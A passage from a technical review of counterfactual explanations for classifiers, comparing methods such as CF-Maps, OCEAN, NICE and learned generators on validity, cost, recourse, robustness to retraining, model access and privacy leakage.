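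LIRE and EECE answered every query. Feature Tweaking failed on 41% to 93% of them, and more often as forests grew. On PD, its failure rate rose from 55.5% with five trees to 79.3% with 100. This fits the three-tree example, since a single leaf controls a smaller share of the vote in a larger forest. But Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, also using 100 trees, report that Feature Tweaking gave valid answers for all ten of their breast cancer queries, so the failure rate seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

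The choice of queries may be one reason. When a test set had fewer than 1,000 records, the experiment added random points to reach 1,000 queries. The test sets for BC, PD and SE have only about 137, 154 and 42 records, so most of their queries must have been random points. Such points can lie far from any record, which probably makes LIRE look worse than it would for real applicants. On FI, where the test set was large enough, LIRE's answers were only 1.3 times as far away as the optimal ones.

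EECE is the strongest alternative to CF-Maps on small forests. On PD, it took 16 seconds to prepare, while CF-Maps took 467. It also answered queries slightly faster and came within about 10% of the optimal distance on average. A bank that doesn't need a certificate gains little from the map in such a case. On larger forests, EECE loses its speed advantage. With 1,000 trees of depth 10 on FI, it needed 8,011 seconds to prepare and 6.7 seconds per query, while CF-Maps needed 10.6 seconds and 7.4 milliseconds.

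### What retraining does to the break-even

The break-even point also depends on the solver a bank would otherwise use. OCEAN averaged 43 seconds per query on PD, but Parmentier and Vidal measured averages of 0.5 to 3 seconds for it on their own data sets. The comparison leaves out CPCF, the faster exact solver of Khouna and colleagues. If an exact solver took 3 seconds per query on PD and needed no more preparation than OCEAN, CF-Maps would break even after about 153 queries instead of 11.

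Preparation takes a long time for large forests with many thresholds. On BC, preparation time rose from 532 seconds for 100 trees of depth 8 to 6,633 seconds (about 1 hour 50 minutes) for 1,000 trees of depth 10. Queries still took no more than 38 milliseconds in any configuration.

Each map describes one forest, so a deployer has to build a new map whenever the model changes, and the break-even count starts again. With a model like the depth-5 forest on BC, a deployer who retrains every week needs at least 505 requests a week for the map to save any computing time. With only 300 requests, OCEAN would use less computing time in total, but each person would wait 1.1 seconds instead of 45 milliseconds. Which matters more, total computing time or the wait per request, depends on whether someone is waiting for the answer. The bank can also build the new map before it puts the new model into service,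 which delays the release but doesn't keep applicants waiting.

LIRE is much cheaper to rebuild. On the largest BC forest, it needed 37 seconds where CF-Maps needed 6,633.

### Stopping the map early

A budgeted version of CF-Maps stops once it has found a fixed number of boxes with a known decision, and it tracks the parts of the feature space it has not resolved.

The algorithm starts with the whole space as one region and tries to prove that the forest makes the same decision throughout. To prove approval, it considers every leaf that an application in the region could reach in each tree, and picks the one least favourable to approval. If the forest would approve even with all of these worst leaves, every application in the region is certain to be approved. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the region at one of the forest's thresholds and tries again, starting with the regions that contain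 the most training records.

In the bank with three income thresholds, the first tree approves everyone in the region from $38,000 to $44,000, the third rejects everyone, and the second could do either. The method can't prove either decision for the whole region, so it splits the region at $40,000. Two trees always approve above that income and two always reject below it, so the method can prove a decision for each part. With many features, it may be impossible for one input to reach the worst leaves of different trees, and the method then splits regions it could have left whole.

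At query time, let U be the distance to the nearest box that the forest is known to approve, and L the distance to the nearest unresolved region. The optimal distance d* then satisfies:

min(U, L) ≤ d* ≤ U

The upper limit holds because the answer at distance U is valid. The lower limit holds because any closer approval must be inside an unresolved region, and all of those are at least L away. Suppose U is $8,000. If L is $9,000, no unresolved region is close enough to contain a better answer, so the answer is optimal. If L is $6,500, a better answer may exist, but it can save the applicant at most $1,500.

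With a limit of one million boxes, preparation for the 1,000-tree BC forest fell from 6,633 to 180 seconds, and every answer in the tests was still proved optimal. For 100 trees of depth 8, it fell from 532 to 18 seconds. If OCEAN took 1.1 seconds per query, as it did on the shallower BC forest, the time saved would make up for those 18 seconds after about 14 queries.

Smaller budgets weaken the guarantee quickly. With 10,000 boxes on the same 1,000-tree forest, preparation took 17 seconds, but only 7.6% of answers were provably optimal. The answers were on average 11% further away than necessary, and the certified limits on this excess averaged 34% of the optimal distance. On PD, none of the answers was provably optimal at that budget, and they were 74% further away than necessary. The budget limits the number of settled boxes but not the running time, because the method may examine and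 split many regions before it settles one.

### Training a network to produce counterfactuals

All these methods need the forest's thresholds. A bank that can only query its model can instead train a generator, a second model that takes an application and outputs a counterfactual. Training is slow, but each explanation then takes a single pass through a neural network.

Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, train a generator by trial and error, using only predicted labels from the classifier and a set of training data. They first train an autoencoder, which compresses each application into a short code. Training then repeats the following steps:

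1. A network called the actor receives the code of a training record, its predicted class, a target class and the constraints. It outputs a new code.
2. The autoencoder turns this code into an application, and the software moves any forbidden value into the permitted range.
3. The classifier labels the result. The reward is 1 if the label matches the target and 0 if not.
4. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward from the code.
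5. The actor adjusts its weights to raise the critic's prediction, while penalties push it towards small changes and realistic records.

The actor uses the critic's gradient in place of the one the classifier doesn't supply. The critic is a neural network, so its gradient is available even when the classifier is a tree ensemble.

The constraints vary at random during training, so one generator can serve people with different limits. For a numerical feature, the actor receives the permitted decrease and increase as shares of the feature's range. If ages in the data span 50 years and an applicant's age may rise by up to five years but not fall, the actor receives 0 and 0.1.

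Samoilescu and colleagues tested the generator on five data sets with five types of classifier, including random forests and boosted trees. It produced up to 1,000 counterfactuals within a few seconds. The table compares the share of valid counterfactuals from the generator, from returning the nearest permitted record in the target class, and from DiCE's random-sampling mode.

| Data set | Learned generator | Nearest record | DiCE, random sampling |
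|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 98.6% | 91.0% | 99.9% |
| Breast cancer | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Forest cover | 86.8% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Bank marketing | 98.3% | 100% | 99.98% |
| Spam | 99.2% | 100% | 99.6% |

In the census test, four features were frozen and age could only rise. For 9% of people, no record in the target class met these limits, so methods that need an existing record could not give them a counterfactual. The generator produced one for most of these people because it can create combinations of features that don't appear in the data. DiCE was valid slightly more often than the generator, but its valid answers changed the numerical features about nine times as much, although they changed fewer categorical ones.

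CounteRGAN (Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues, 2020) trains a generator that outputs only the changes to a record x, G(x), so the counterfactual is x + G(x). A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real records from these counterfactuals, while the generator learns to produce counterfactuals that the discriminator classifies as real. In the main version, the generator also learns from the classifier's score for each counterfactual, which requires the classifier's gradients. Nemirovsky and colleagues report that CounteRGAN is between 50 and 90,000 times faster than existing methods.

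Nemirovsky and colleagues offer another version for classifiers without gradients, which needs only the classifier's scores for the training records. It weights each real record by its score for the desired class, so the discriminator learns to favour records that the classifier scores highly for that class. They prove that with ideal training the generator's outputs follow the distribution of the real data, reweighted by these scores.

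This result also implies that some outputs can be invalid. Suppose half of a bank's customers score 0.9 for approval and the other half 0.3, with a threshold of 0.5. The weights make the first group three times as common as the second in the generator's outputs. Even a perfectly trained generator would therefore produce applications like the second group's a quarter of the time, and the bank would reject them. This training doesn't correct the error because it never has the classifier score the generator's own outputs.

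**FastAR** treats the task as a Markov decision process, in which a policy picks a series of changes, choosing each one based on the application as changed so far. It works with any classifier. However, *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found that one trained FastAR model handles only one desired outcome. To explain both approvals and rejections, a bank would have to train two models and retrain both whenever the classifier changed.

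**CounterNet** needs the most control over the classifier, because it trains the classifier and the generator together. A bank designing a new neural network could use it, but a bank that already has a classifier, or buys its scores, could not. It also needs a differentiable model, which rules out ordinary tree ensembles.

*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies the actor and critic approach to time series such as heart traces and sensor readings. The method also needs only predicted labels and training data. It works on an autoencoder's codes because changing each time point separately tends to produce jagged, unrealistic curves.

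On average across 13 data sets, about 95% of the learned generator's counterfactuals changed the prediction, with rates mostly between 80% and 100% on individual data sets. Two methods that optimise each series separately often came close to 100% but fell below 70% on some data sets. The generator's outputs looked more like real series on three outlier tests, but their total change was larger because the autoencoder spreads a change over the whole series.

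As with the break-even for CF-Maps, whether training a generator in advance saves time depends on the number of series to explain. On a data set with 28 test series, training took up most of the total time, and methods without training could be faster. On the largest test sets, such as one with 2,850 series, the generator had the lowest total time.

### Why a fast generator can return invalid results

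LIRE and CF-Maps return a point from a box where the classifier's decision is already known. The decision for a generator's output is not known in advance, because the generator learns to succeed on average over the training data and a single pass through the network does not check each person's result. The actor also learns from the critic's estimate of the reward, so if that estimate is wrong near a threshold, the actor learns to stop on the wrong side of it. The penalties on large changes make this worse by rewarding answers that only just reach the target or fall just short.

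The generator of Samoilescu and colleagues is deterministic, so if it gives an applicant an invalid answer, running it again gives the same one. Randomly varying the constraints within the permitted limits produces different answers, but a smaller share of them are valid. On the forest cover data, the share fell from 86.8% to 76.6%.

The deployer can detect any failure with one call to the classifier and pass that case to a slower method. *Counterfactual Maps* suggests a similar arrangement, with a fast method for most queries and an exact solver for the difficult ones. The generator succeeded for 98.6% of people in the census data, so about 14 in 1,000 would need the solver. At the speeds OCEAN reached on the five data sets, those 14 would take between 9 seconds and 10 minutes in total. A bank that sees only labels cannot run OCEAN and would have to use the nearest permitted record, which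 did not exist for 9% of people in the same census test.

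## The case against requiring an answer for every prediction

An applicant may still have options when no past customer meets her limits. But for some people, such as a loan applicant whose income is fixed and whose age cannot exceed 100, no permitted change reverses the decision. A method that must always answer can only recommend that she change her income or exceed that age, both of which her limits rule out. Critics of full coverage think the method should instead return a proof that she has no option.

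### Proving that a linear model leaves no option

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, call a person's ability to change a model's decision **recourse**. They check for it in linear classifiers, which approve an application x when a weighted sum of its features, w·x, is at least zero. For each changeable feature j, the deployer lists the permitted changes aⱼₖ and their costs cⱼₖ. An integer program, much like those in the exact solvers, then looks for the cheapest combination that leads to approval:

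minimise Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖvⱼₖ subject to

Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ ≥ −w·x

aⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖvⱼₖ for each j

uⱼ + Σₖ vⱼₖ = 1 for each j

all uⱼ and vⱼₖ are 0 or 1

The switch vⱼₖ selects one change from the list for feature j, and uⱼ selects no change. The first condition requires the changes to make up the applicant's shortfall. The solver either returns the working combination with the lowest objective value or proves that no combination works. This took under 0.1 seconds in the experiments.

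Suppose a bank gives 2 points for never having defaulted, 1 for having a savings account and 1 for having at most three credit cards, and approves applicants with at least 3 points. An applicant who has defaulted, has no savings account and holds five cards has 0 points. She can't undo the default, so she can reach at most 2 points and the program has no solution. Here one can add up the best values by hand, but a solver becomes useful when rules connect the features, for example by allowing only one change within a group.

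Ustun and colleagues found the same problem in models trained on data about 30,000 credit card customers. They trained logistic regressions with a penalty that removes features, at nine strengths. Strengthening the penalty hardly affected the error rate, but it removed changeable features, so fewer people had recourse. Among those who still did, the median person had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles instead of 20. The others had no recourse because of a feature that recorded whether they had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording only recent defaults. In the example, the applicant would then regain 2 points with time and could reach 3 by opening a savings account.

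Whether recourse exists also depends on the limits the deployer sets on changes to each feature. If income can rise without limit and the model's score rises with income, everybody has recourse, although some people might need to earn millions. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, so that the program does not wrongly report that someone has no recourse, and use the difficulty of the required changes to identify unrealistic demands.

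The proof works only for linear models. One could approximate a nonlinear model with a linear one near the applicant, but a failed search on the approximation would prove nothing about the real model.

### Listing everything a person can reach

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, offer a proof that works for any classifier and needs only its predicted labels. If A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with features x, including doing nothing, her **reachable set** is:

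R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}

The deployer submits to the classifier every point the person can reach through permitted actions. If the classifier approves any of them, she has recourse. If it rejects them all, she has a **fixed prediction**, one that none of her permitted actions can change. The exact solvers for trees and neural networks need the whole model to prove that a prediction is fixed. Kothari and colleagues avoid needing the whole model by requiring features with a limited number of values, which makes the set of points finite.

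The example has two binary features: whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change from no to yes, but not back. The data contain 150 people, 90 of whom repaid their loans.

| Applied before | 60 or older | Repaid | Did not repay | Most accurate decision | Reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Approve | All four rows |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Approve | This row and the last |
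| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Approve | This row and the last |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Reject | This row only |

The most accurate classifier rejects the 42 people in the last row, including 15 who repaid. They cannot become younger or withdraw an earlier application, so they cannot move to another row and their predictions are fixed. A method without constraints would still find a counterfactual for each of them, such as being under 60. Only approving them immediately would give them recourse. The classifier would then be right about 90 people instead of 102, and its accuracy would fall from 68% to 60%.

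A deployer can sometimes show that recourse exists without querying the model. The last row contains 15 of the 90 people who repaid, or 16.7%. A model that wrongly rejects fewer than 16.7% of the people who repaid cannot have rejected all 15, so it must approve this row. The classifier in the example wrongly rejects exactly 16.7% of them, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

To build a reachable set, a solver finds the smallest permitted action, adds the resulting point to a list, rules that action out and repeats until no action remains. The list can become very long, because ten features with five reachable values each give almost ten million points. Kothari and colleagues reduce the solver's work by building a separate list for each group of features that can change independently, then combining the lists. The bank can reuse the same sets for every model it considers. If a list is incomplete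 and the model rejects every point on it, the method reports that it cannot determine whether any reachable point would be accepted.

Kothari and colleagues measured how many rejected people had fixed predictions in three credit data sets:

| Data set | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
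| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The analysis applied only constraints that hold for everybody, such as physical limits, so real applicants probably have fewer options than it allowed. The random forest and the boosted trees performed about equally well on the FICO data, but the forest left many more people without recourse. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the forest left almost nobody without recourse, so a bank has to check each model it is considering.

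The results also depend heavily on rules that link features, such as a rule that a person's age must increase when their account history gets longer. Under simpler rules, which only limit the direction of changes and require whole numbers, about 99% of the people whom the logistic regression rejected on the FICO data appeared to have recourse.

Kothari and colleagues then checked the answers that DiCE gave. On the FICO data with boosted trees, it returned a counterfactual for 57.3% of rejected people: 15.2% got one they could act on, and 42.1% got an impossible one that broke a constraint. DiCE returned nothing for nearly everyone who had no option, so few of the impossible answers went to them. With the random forest on Give Me Some Credit, just 0.2% of rejected people had no option, but 57.7% got an impossible answer. Most of these failures are therefore a stronger argument for handling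 constraints better than for giving no answer.

### Continuous features, whole groups and retrained models

Reachable sets cannot prove anything about features such as exact income, which have too many values to list. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) instead samples permitted changes at random. If 299 samples all fail, the deployer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of permitted changes would succeed. This works for any model and any mix of features, but it is weaker than a proof. If one in 200 permitted changes would succeed, all 299 samples would still fail about 22% of the time.

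Cheon and colleagues applied the test to models that predict whether defendants released in New York State will be rearrested. They allowed past arrests to fall to zero and participation in programmes to rise. Of the defendants predicted to be rearrested, 17.3% had fixed predictions by the 1% standard, so even clearing their record would hardly ever have changed the prediction. Most of these predictions were no longer fixed when age at release or the record of drug abuse could change, which suggests that the model relied on those features more than on criminal history.

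Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, prove for linear classifiers that everyone in a region has a fixed prediction, including people who are not in the data. Suppose the bank that requires income plus 80 times age to reach 43,120 considers applicants who cannot change their income, earn at most $35,000 and can live to at most 100:

income ≤ 35,000

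80 × age ≤ 8,000

Adding the two gives a total of at most 43,000, so none of these applicants can reach the threshold. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a contradiction exists whenever a set of linear inequalities in continuous variables has no solution. ReVer, the method of Lawless and colleagues, searches for the largest region together with the weights that produce the contradiction. If some features are discrete, ReVer may need a separate contradiction for each combination of their values.

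ReVer needs no data about individuals, so an outside auditor can use it on a published scoring formula. According to Cheon and colleagues, the ReVer work showed that a risk score from the Pennsylvania sentencing commission predicts that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, whatever his criminal history. Other organisations had audited the score earlier without noticing this.

A deployer who controls training can also reduce the number of people without recourse. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) trains boosted trees to reach a requested rate of recourse, counting only changes that move a person by at most 10 or 20 percentiles in total across all features. In ordinary boosted models, a search found such changes for between 9% and 73% of rejected people. On the FICO data with the 10-percentile limit, the search found changes for 9% of the people rejected by an ordinary model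 and 91% of those rejected by a CERBO model. The ordinary model was 72.8% accurate and the CERBO model 71.9%.

### Four quantities behind the word "coverage"

A method can return a point that does not change the decision, or one that changes it but breaks a constraint. A point that meets both requirements may no longer change the decision after the bank retrains its model. Brughmans and colleagues require a changed decision for coverage, while Pal and colleagues call a counterfactual valid only if it also meets the constraints.

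In this invented example, 1,000 rejected applicants ask for an explanation:

| What the method achieves | Applicants | Share of the row above | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a point | 960 | 96% | 96% |
| The point changes the decision | 900 | 93.75% | 90% |
| It also meets the constraints | 720 | 80% | 72% |
| It still works after retraining | 576 | 80% | 57.6% |

Multiplying the shares in the third column gives 0.96 × 0.9375 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. The bank could truthfully report 96% coverage even though only 57.6% of applicants got an explanation that they could act on and that was still valid after retraining.

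Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 applicants have no permitted option. Before retraining, the method gave 720 applicants a permitted counterfactual, which is 72% of all applicants but 90% of the 800 who could have received one. The 72% measures how many applicants received an option they can act on, and the 90% measures how well the search works. If the method also proves that the other 200 have no option, it has given the right output to 920 people, or 92%. After retraining, the share with a permitted counterfactual is 57.6% of all applicants and 72% of the 800.

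Hossain and colleagues used an exact solver to check 100 rejected people per model and found that 79% of those rejected by CERBO's models had an option they could manage. Their ordinary search found one for 77%. That rate looks mediocre when everyone is counted, but the search succeeded for about 97% of the people who had such an option.

A deployer can leave people out of the coverage denominator only after proving that they have no option. DiCE returned nothing for 42.7% of the people whom the boosted trees rejected on the FICO data, and about half of them had an option that it missed. It gave permitted answers to 15.2% of all rejected people and 19.6% of those with an option. Dropping everyone for whom it returned nothing would raise its coverage to 26.5%, because the calculation would also exclude the people whose options it missed.

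### What retraining does to the answers

An applicant may need months to get her raise, and the bank may have a new model by then. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested how often counterfactuals still work after a model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four data sets and produced 200 changed versions of each network. The changes were of eight kinds, including new random starting weights, different training data, another architecture and small random shifts in the weights. They then multiplied three figures: the share of requests that got a counterfactual, the share of those counterfactuals that were valid on the original model, and the average share of changed models on which the valid ones still worked.

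The table shows some of the results for breast cancer data. RBR allows for shifts in the data near the decision boundary, APΔS tests its answers against small random changes to the network's weights, and RobX looks for points where the score is high and stable. Distance is the average change per feature, with each change scaled by how much the feature typically varies.

| Method | Returns a point | Valid on the original model | Still valid on changed models | Product | Distance |
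|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBR | 100% | 100% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 1.10 |
| APΔS | 90.4% | 100% | 58.5% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.62 |
| Penalty method | 100% | 100% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| Nearest record | 100% | 100% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 1.55 |

RBR falls from 100% to 77.1%, and APΔS falls from 90.4% to 53.1%. (Multiplying the rounded averages for APΔS gives 52.9%, but the published figure is the average of the products for the five networks.) APΔS failed on 9.6% of requests because its search reached its 30-second limit.

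APΔS's probabilistic guarantee covers only small changes to a network's weights, so a bank that retrains from scratch cannot rely on it. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the method's answers remained valid after small changes, but only 11% did after retraining from new random weights. Across the four data sets, the small changes altered about 1% of the networks' predictions, while retraining from new random weights altered 4.6%.

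A new model that makes the same prediction as the old one for 95% of people can still invalidate most of the counterfactuals, because methods that minimise distance place them next to the decision boundary. A slight shift in the boundary may leave them on the wrong side. On the FICO data, the penalty method's counterfactuals remained valid only 52.1% of the time when the model changed. Counterfactuals certified as optimal have the same problem, since the closest possible counterfactual has almost no margin.

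Asking for a larger change makes the answer safer, but only up to a point. On the FICO data, RobX's balanced and strict settings both had a survival rate of 100.0%, but the strict setting raised the distance from 0.96 to 1.37, so applicants would have had to make changes over 40% larger for no measurable benefit.

The RobX experiment treated no features as immutable, so its results do not account for limits on what people can change. Its perfect score on the FICO data therefore does not conflict with Kothari and colleagues' finding that more than a fifth of rejected people in that data had no option for reversing the decision.

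Brughmans and colleagues ran a simpler test on their 40 data sets, checking whether counterfactuals for one classifier also worked on another trained on the same data. When NICE returned the whole nearest unlike neighbour for the neural network, 94.3% of its counterfactuals also worked on the random forest. When it copied as few features as possible, only 68.3% did. For counterfactuals generated for the forest and tested on the network, the figures were 80.9% and 64.4%. The What-If Tool also returns whole records, but without checking that the classifier labels them correctly, and 85.6% of its counterfactuals for the network worked on the forest. That lower rate fits the argument for NICE's check, although the two methods also measure distance differently.

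The shorter explanation may be easier to follow, but if the bank switches to a new type of model, about a third of the applicants who receive it could be turned down again when they return. Retraining can also make a proof of infeasibility out of date, because an applicant may have an option under the next model. The bank should therefore tell her that nothing would change the current model's decision, not that she should never apply again.

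### Explanations for people who do not need to act

All these objections assume that the reader of an explanation wants to change the decision. Brughmans and colleagues ask for full coverage with a different user in mind. Belgian customs processes about 9.5 declarations a second, and a model selects the risky ones for officers to inspect. An officer wants to know why the model flagged a shipment, because the reason may point to a particular kind of fraud, such as a false statement of origin.

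Suppose the model would have cleared the shipment if it had come from another country. A method with actionability constraints would discard this counterfactual because nobody can change where a shipment came from, but it may be the most useful one for the officer. An empty answer could also mislead her, since Brughmans and colleagues warn that officers might take it as a sign that the model is unsure. NICE suits this use well because it guarantees an answer when no constraints are imposed.

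A fixed prediction may even be desirable. Kothari and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where a malicious user should not be able to escape detection by adjusting a few features. The platform would then welcome a proof that no permitted change alters the prediction.

A correct reason for a denial can also be poor advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for US public housing fails for two separate reasons: its assets exceed $100,000 and it owns a suitable home. A language model explains the denial by citing only the assets. The explanation is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the home will still disqualify it. In six of the seven rule systems the paper examined, when a denial had several correct reasons, fixing any one of them alone would almost never have been enough to reverse it. This result weights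 possible cases equally, so it does not measure how often real applicants face the problem.

A valid counterfactual avoids this mistake because it has to change the decision, so it would include both the assets and the home. But it can still be useless as advice if it includes something the person cannot change. Ustun and colleagues make the opposite point, that the actions that would reverse a decision may not reflect the main reasons for it.

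A rejected applicant may need both kinds of explanation. The bank could tell a 64-year-old with a previous application that its model would have approved her if she were under 60, and that nothing she can do now would change the result. The first comes from a search without constraints and gives her grounds to contest the use of age. The second comes from an infeasibility proof and saves her from working on an application that the current model will still reject.

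## How much access deployers have, and what it exposes

The bank can tell the 64-year-old that nothing she can do would change the result only if it has every parameter of its model or enough queries to test every application she could reach. Researchers disagree about how much access an explainer should assume. Brughmans and colleagues require an explainer to work with only the classifier's inputs and outputs, because today's best classifiers may fall behind within a few years and deployers should be free to replace them. Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021) object in *CounterNet* that methods which treat the classifier as finished and closed mainly suit people who have to explain someone else's proprietary model. They consider these methods a poor fit for a company legally required to give its users both a decision and an explanation. Such a company usually runs the model itself and often trains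 it.

### What each level of access provides

Verma and colleagues sort algorithms by whether they need only the model's prediction function, its gradients or its complete internals. Of the 29 algorithms in their main comparison, 10 need only the prediction function, 9 need gradients, 8 need the complete model, and 2 can run with or without gradients. This scale leaves out access to training data, so FACE, for example, is classed as a black-box method even though it works by finding paths between training records. The table below lists data and control of training as separate levels, and distinguishes access to labels from access to scores.

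| Access | Example | What the deployer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels | Growing Spheres | Counterfactuals for any classifier with numerical features, without any data |
| Scores | Penalty method with estimated slopes | A measure of how close a rejected application is to approval |
| Training data | NICE, which also needs scores | A valid answer to every unconstrained request, if a suitable record exists |
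| Gradients | DiCE | A faster search among combinations of values that no past customer has |
| All parameters | OCEAN | A proof that no closer counterfactual exists |
| Control of training | CounterNet | A classifier and an explainer that learn together |

A deployer can have one kind of access without the kinds above it. A bank that uses a random forest has all the model's parameters but no gradients. A firm that pays a vendor for scores may have neither the parameters nor the vendor's training data.

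NICE is model-agnostic, but it requires past records with their true labels as well as the ability to query the model. Dandl and colleagues describe it as a method for binary classifiers that output scores.

Access to the training data also helps keep counterfactuals sensible. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) argues that a counterfactual should be connected to that data. Without that connection, a search can end in a small region where the classifier approves only because it has learned something wrong. Growing Spheres has no training data, so it can't check for this connection.

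A deployer who controls training can change the model that needs explaining. Of the methods Guo and colleagues tested on six data sets, only CounterNet consistently produced counterfactuals that were more than 98% valid. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) leaves the design of the network open and changes only how it learns. During training, it generates counterfactuals for the current network and penalises the network when they differ from real records in the desired class. This made the counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible. When the deployer marked some features as unchangeable, the network learned to rely on them less, and the changes needed to reach a valid counterfactual were 19% smaller on average. Both methods need a differentiable model.

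### A bank, a renting firm and an auditor

A bank that trains its own tree ensemble has every threshold in the trees, the training records and its customers' repayment histories. It can use OCEAN or CPCF for certified answers, CF-Maps or LIRE for quick ones, and NICE if it wants a simple method. The trees have no gradients, but FOCUS can use a smoothed copy that does. The bank can also query its model without limit, using only computing time. If it relied on queries alone, it would give up certified answers and gain little.

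Suppose instead that a firm rents a vendor's scoring service. The vendor charges one cent per call and allows 10,000 calls a day, and applications have 20 numerical features. The price and daily limit are invented, but the numbers of calls needed follow from the algorithms.

| Method | Most calls per explanation | Cost | Explanations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest approved record, rechecked once | 1 | $0.01 | 10,000 |
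| Copying the record's values in a fixed order | 20 | $0.20 | 500 |
| NICE | 210 | $2.10 | 47 |
| Penalty method with estimated slopes, 5,000 steps | 200,000 | $2,000 | One every 20 days |

The firm does not have the vendor's training data, but NICE can start from one of the firm's own past customers, because the firm knows who repaid their loans. The firm should recheck that customer's score first, since the vendor may have updated the model. If the model returns only labels, NICE can copy the customer's values in a fixed order.

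The vendor also has a strong reason not to offer gradients. A single gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model, according to *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one experiment it describes, attackers' copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Oksuz and colleagues object that researchers call both kinds of service "black-box", although a service that returns gradients exposes far more than one that returns labels.

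The firm could train its own copy of the model on the vendor's outputs, run any method on the copy, and check each answer with one call to the real model. But this is model extraction, and a vendor may well forbid it.

An outside auditor often has the least access. With labels alone, an auditor can use Growing Spheres to find counterfactuals or the sampling test of Cheon and colleagues to look for fixed predictions. That test takes 299 calls per person, so a limit of 10,000 calls would cover 33 people. Listing everything a person can reach could take millions of calls. ReVer needs no calls, but the auditor must have the scoring formula, and it must be linear.

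Some auditors may get explanations from the organisation instead of access to its model. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* compares 12 methods on 40 data sets and two models, using more than 192,000 explanations, and finds an alarming level of disagreement between the methods. Someone who can choose among several explanations for the same decision can usually pick one that includes or omits a given feature. A bank whose model penalises age could therefore give valid explanations that never mention age. One call to the model would confirm that a supplied counterfactual changes the decision, but it would not show what the bank left out. An auditor with even a few calls can check whether age affects the decision by submitting the same application with different ages.

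### Whether query-only methods last longer

Query-only methods keep working longer than model-specific ones only when a bank switches to another family of models. Model-specific methods still work after ordinary retraining, since OCEAN uses the thresholds of the new forest and DiCE uses the gradients of the new network.

Query-only methods also need maintenance whenever the classifier is retrained. NICE needs new predictions for all the stored records. The generator of Samoilescu and colleagues needs retraining, because it learned to produce counterfactuals for the old model.

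A bank that retrains every month and switches to another model family every four years would have to build 48 maps in that time if it used CF-Maps. At 557 seconds each, the longest preparation time in the tests with 100 trees of depth 5, this takes about seven and a half hours of computing. The switch probably takes more work, because staff have to install and test another explainer, and perhaps get it through an internal review. NICE would save the bank that work once in four years, but the bank would give up certified answers for the whole period. That seems a poor exchange unless it changes families often.

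The argument is much stronger for the firm that rents its classifier. The vendor can replace a neural network with boosted trees without notice, and an explainer that uses only the model's scores would keep running.

### Returning other people's records

In May 2022, Brughmans and colleagues, including David Martens, wrote that counterfactuals let an organisation explain decisions without disclosing trade secrets or private data. Five months later, Martens co-wrote *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022), which shows how the private data can leak, a problem it calls an **explanation linkage attack**.

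*Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) uses an invented bank to show how an explanation can reveal another person's data. Lisa is 21, single, lives in Brussels and earns $50,000, and the bank rejects her. The nearest approved record belongs to Fiona, who is 24, single, lives in Antwerp and earns $60,000. The bank tells Lisa that it would have approved her if she had been three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. If Lisa applies these changes to her own details and knows that Fiona is the only 24-year-old woman from Antwerp in the data, she learns Fiona's income. She also learns that Fiona is single, because relationship status was not among the changes.

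The attack assumes that Lisa knows who is in the data, along with their age, gender and city. In a real bank, identifying someone from these details would often be hard, since thousands of women in Antwerp are about that age. More detailed features make identification easier. Goethals cites a finding that postcode, gender and date of birth together identify 87% of people in the United States.

NICE(none), the What-If Tool and FACE all return real records. The other versions of NICE mix two people's values, which is safer, but they sometimes copy every value that differs between the two and so return a whole real record. Even a partial copy contains some of a real customer's values.

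As a remedy, Goethals and colleagues propose CF-K, which blurs the publicly known features until at least k people in the data match them. In the example, it merges Fiona's record with that of Gina, an approved 27-year-old from Antwerp, and gives the age as 24 to 27. Three women now match, including Ingrid, who is 26. However, the bank's model rejects single women in Antwerp with an income of $60,000 if they are 26 or 27, so the explanation is wrong for two of the four ages in the range. Goethals and colleagues call the share that does lead to approval, here half, the **pureness** of the explanation. CF-K is designed to keep pureness high with as little blurring as possible.

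The table shows results for random forests with k = 10. The second column gives the share of people whose publicly known features match nobody else's. Blurring is the average share of each public feature's range that the explanation covers. It is 0% for an exact value.

| Data set | Unique people | Blurring | Pureness | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 3.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 24.8 s |
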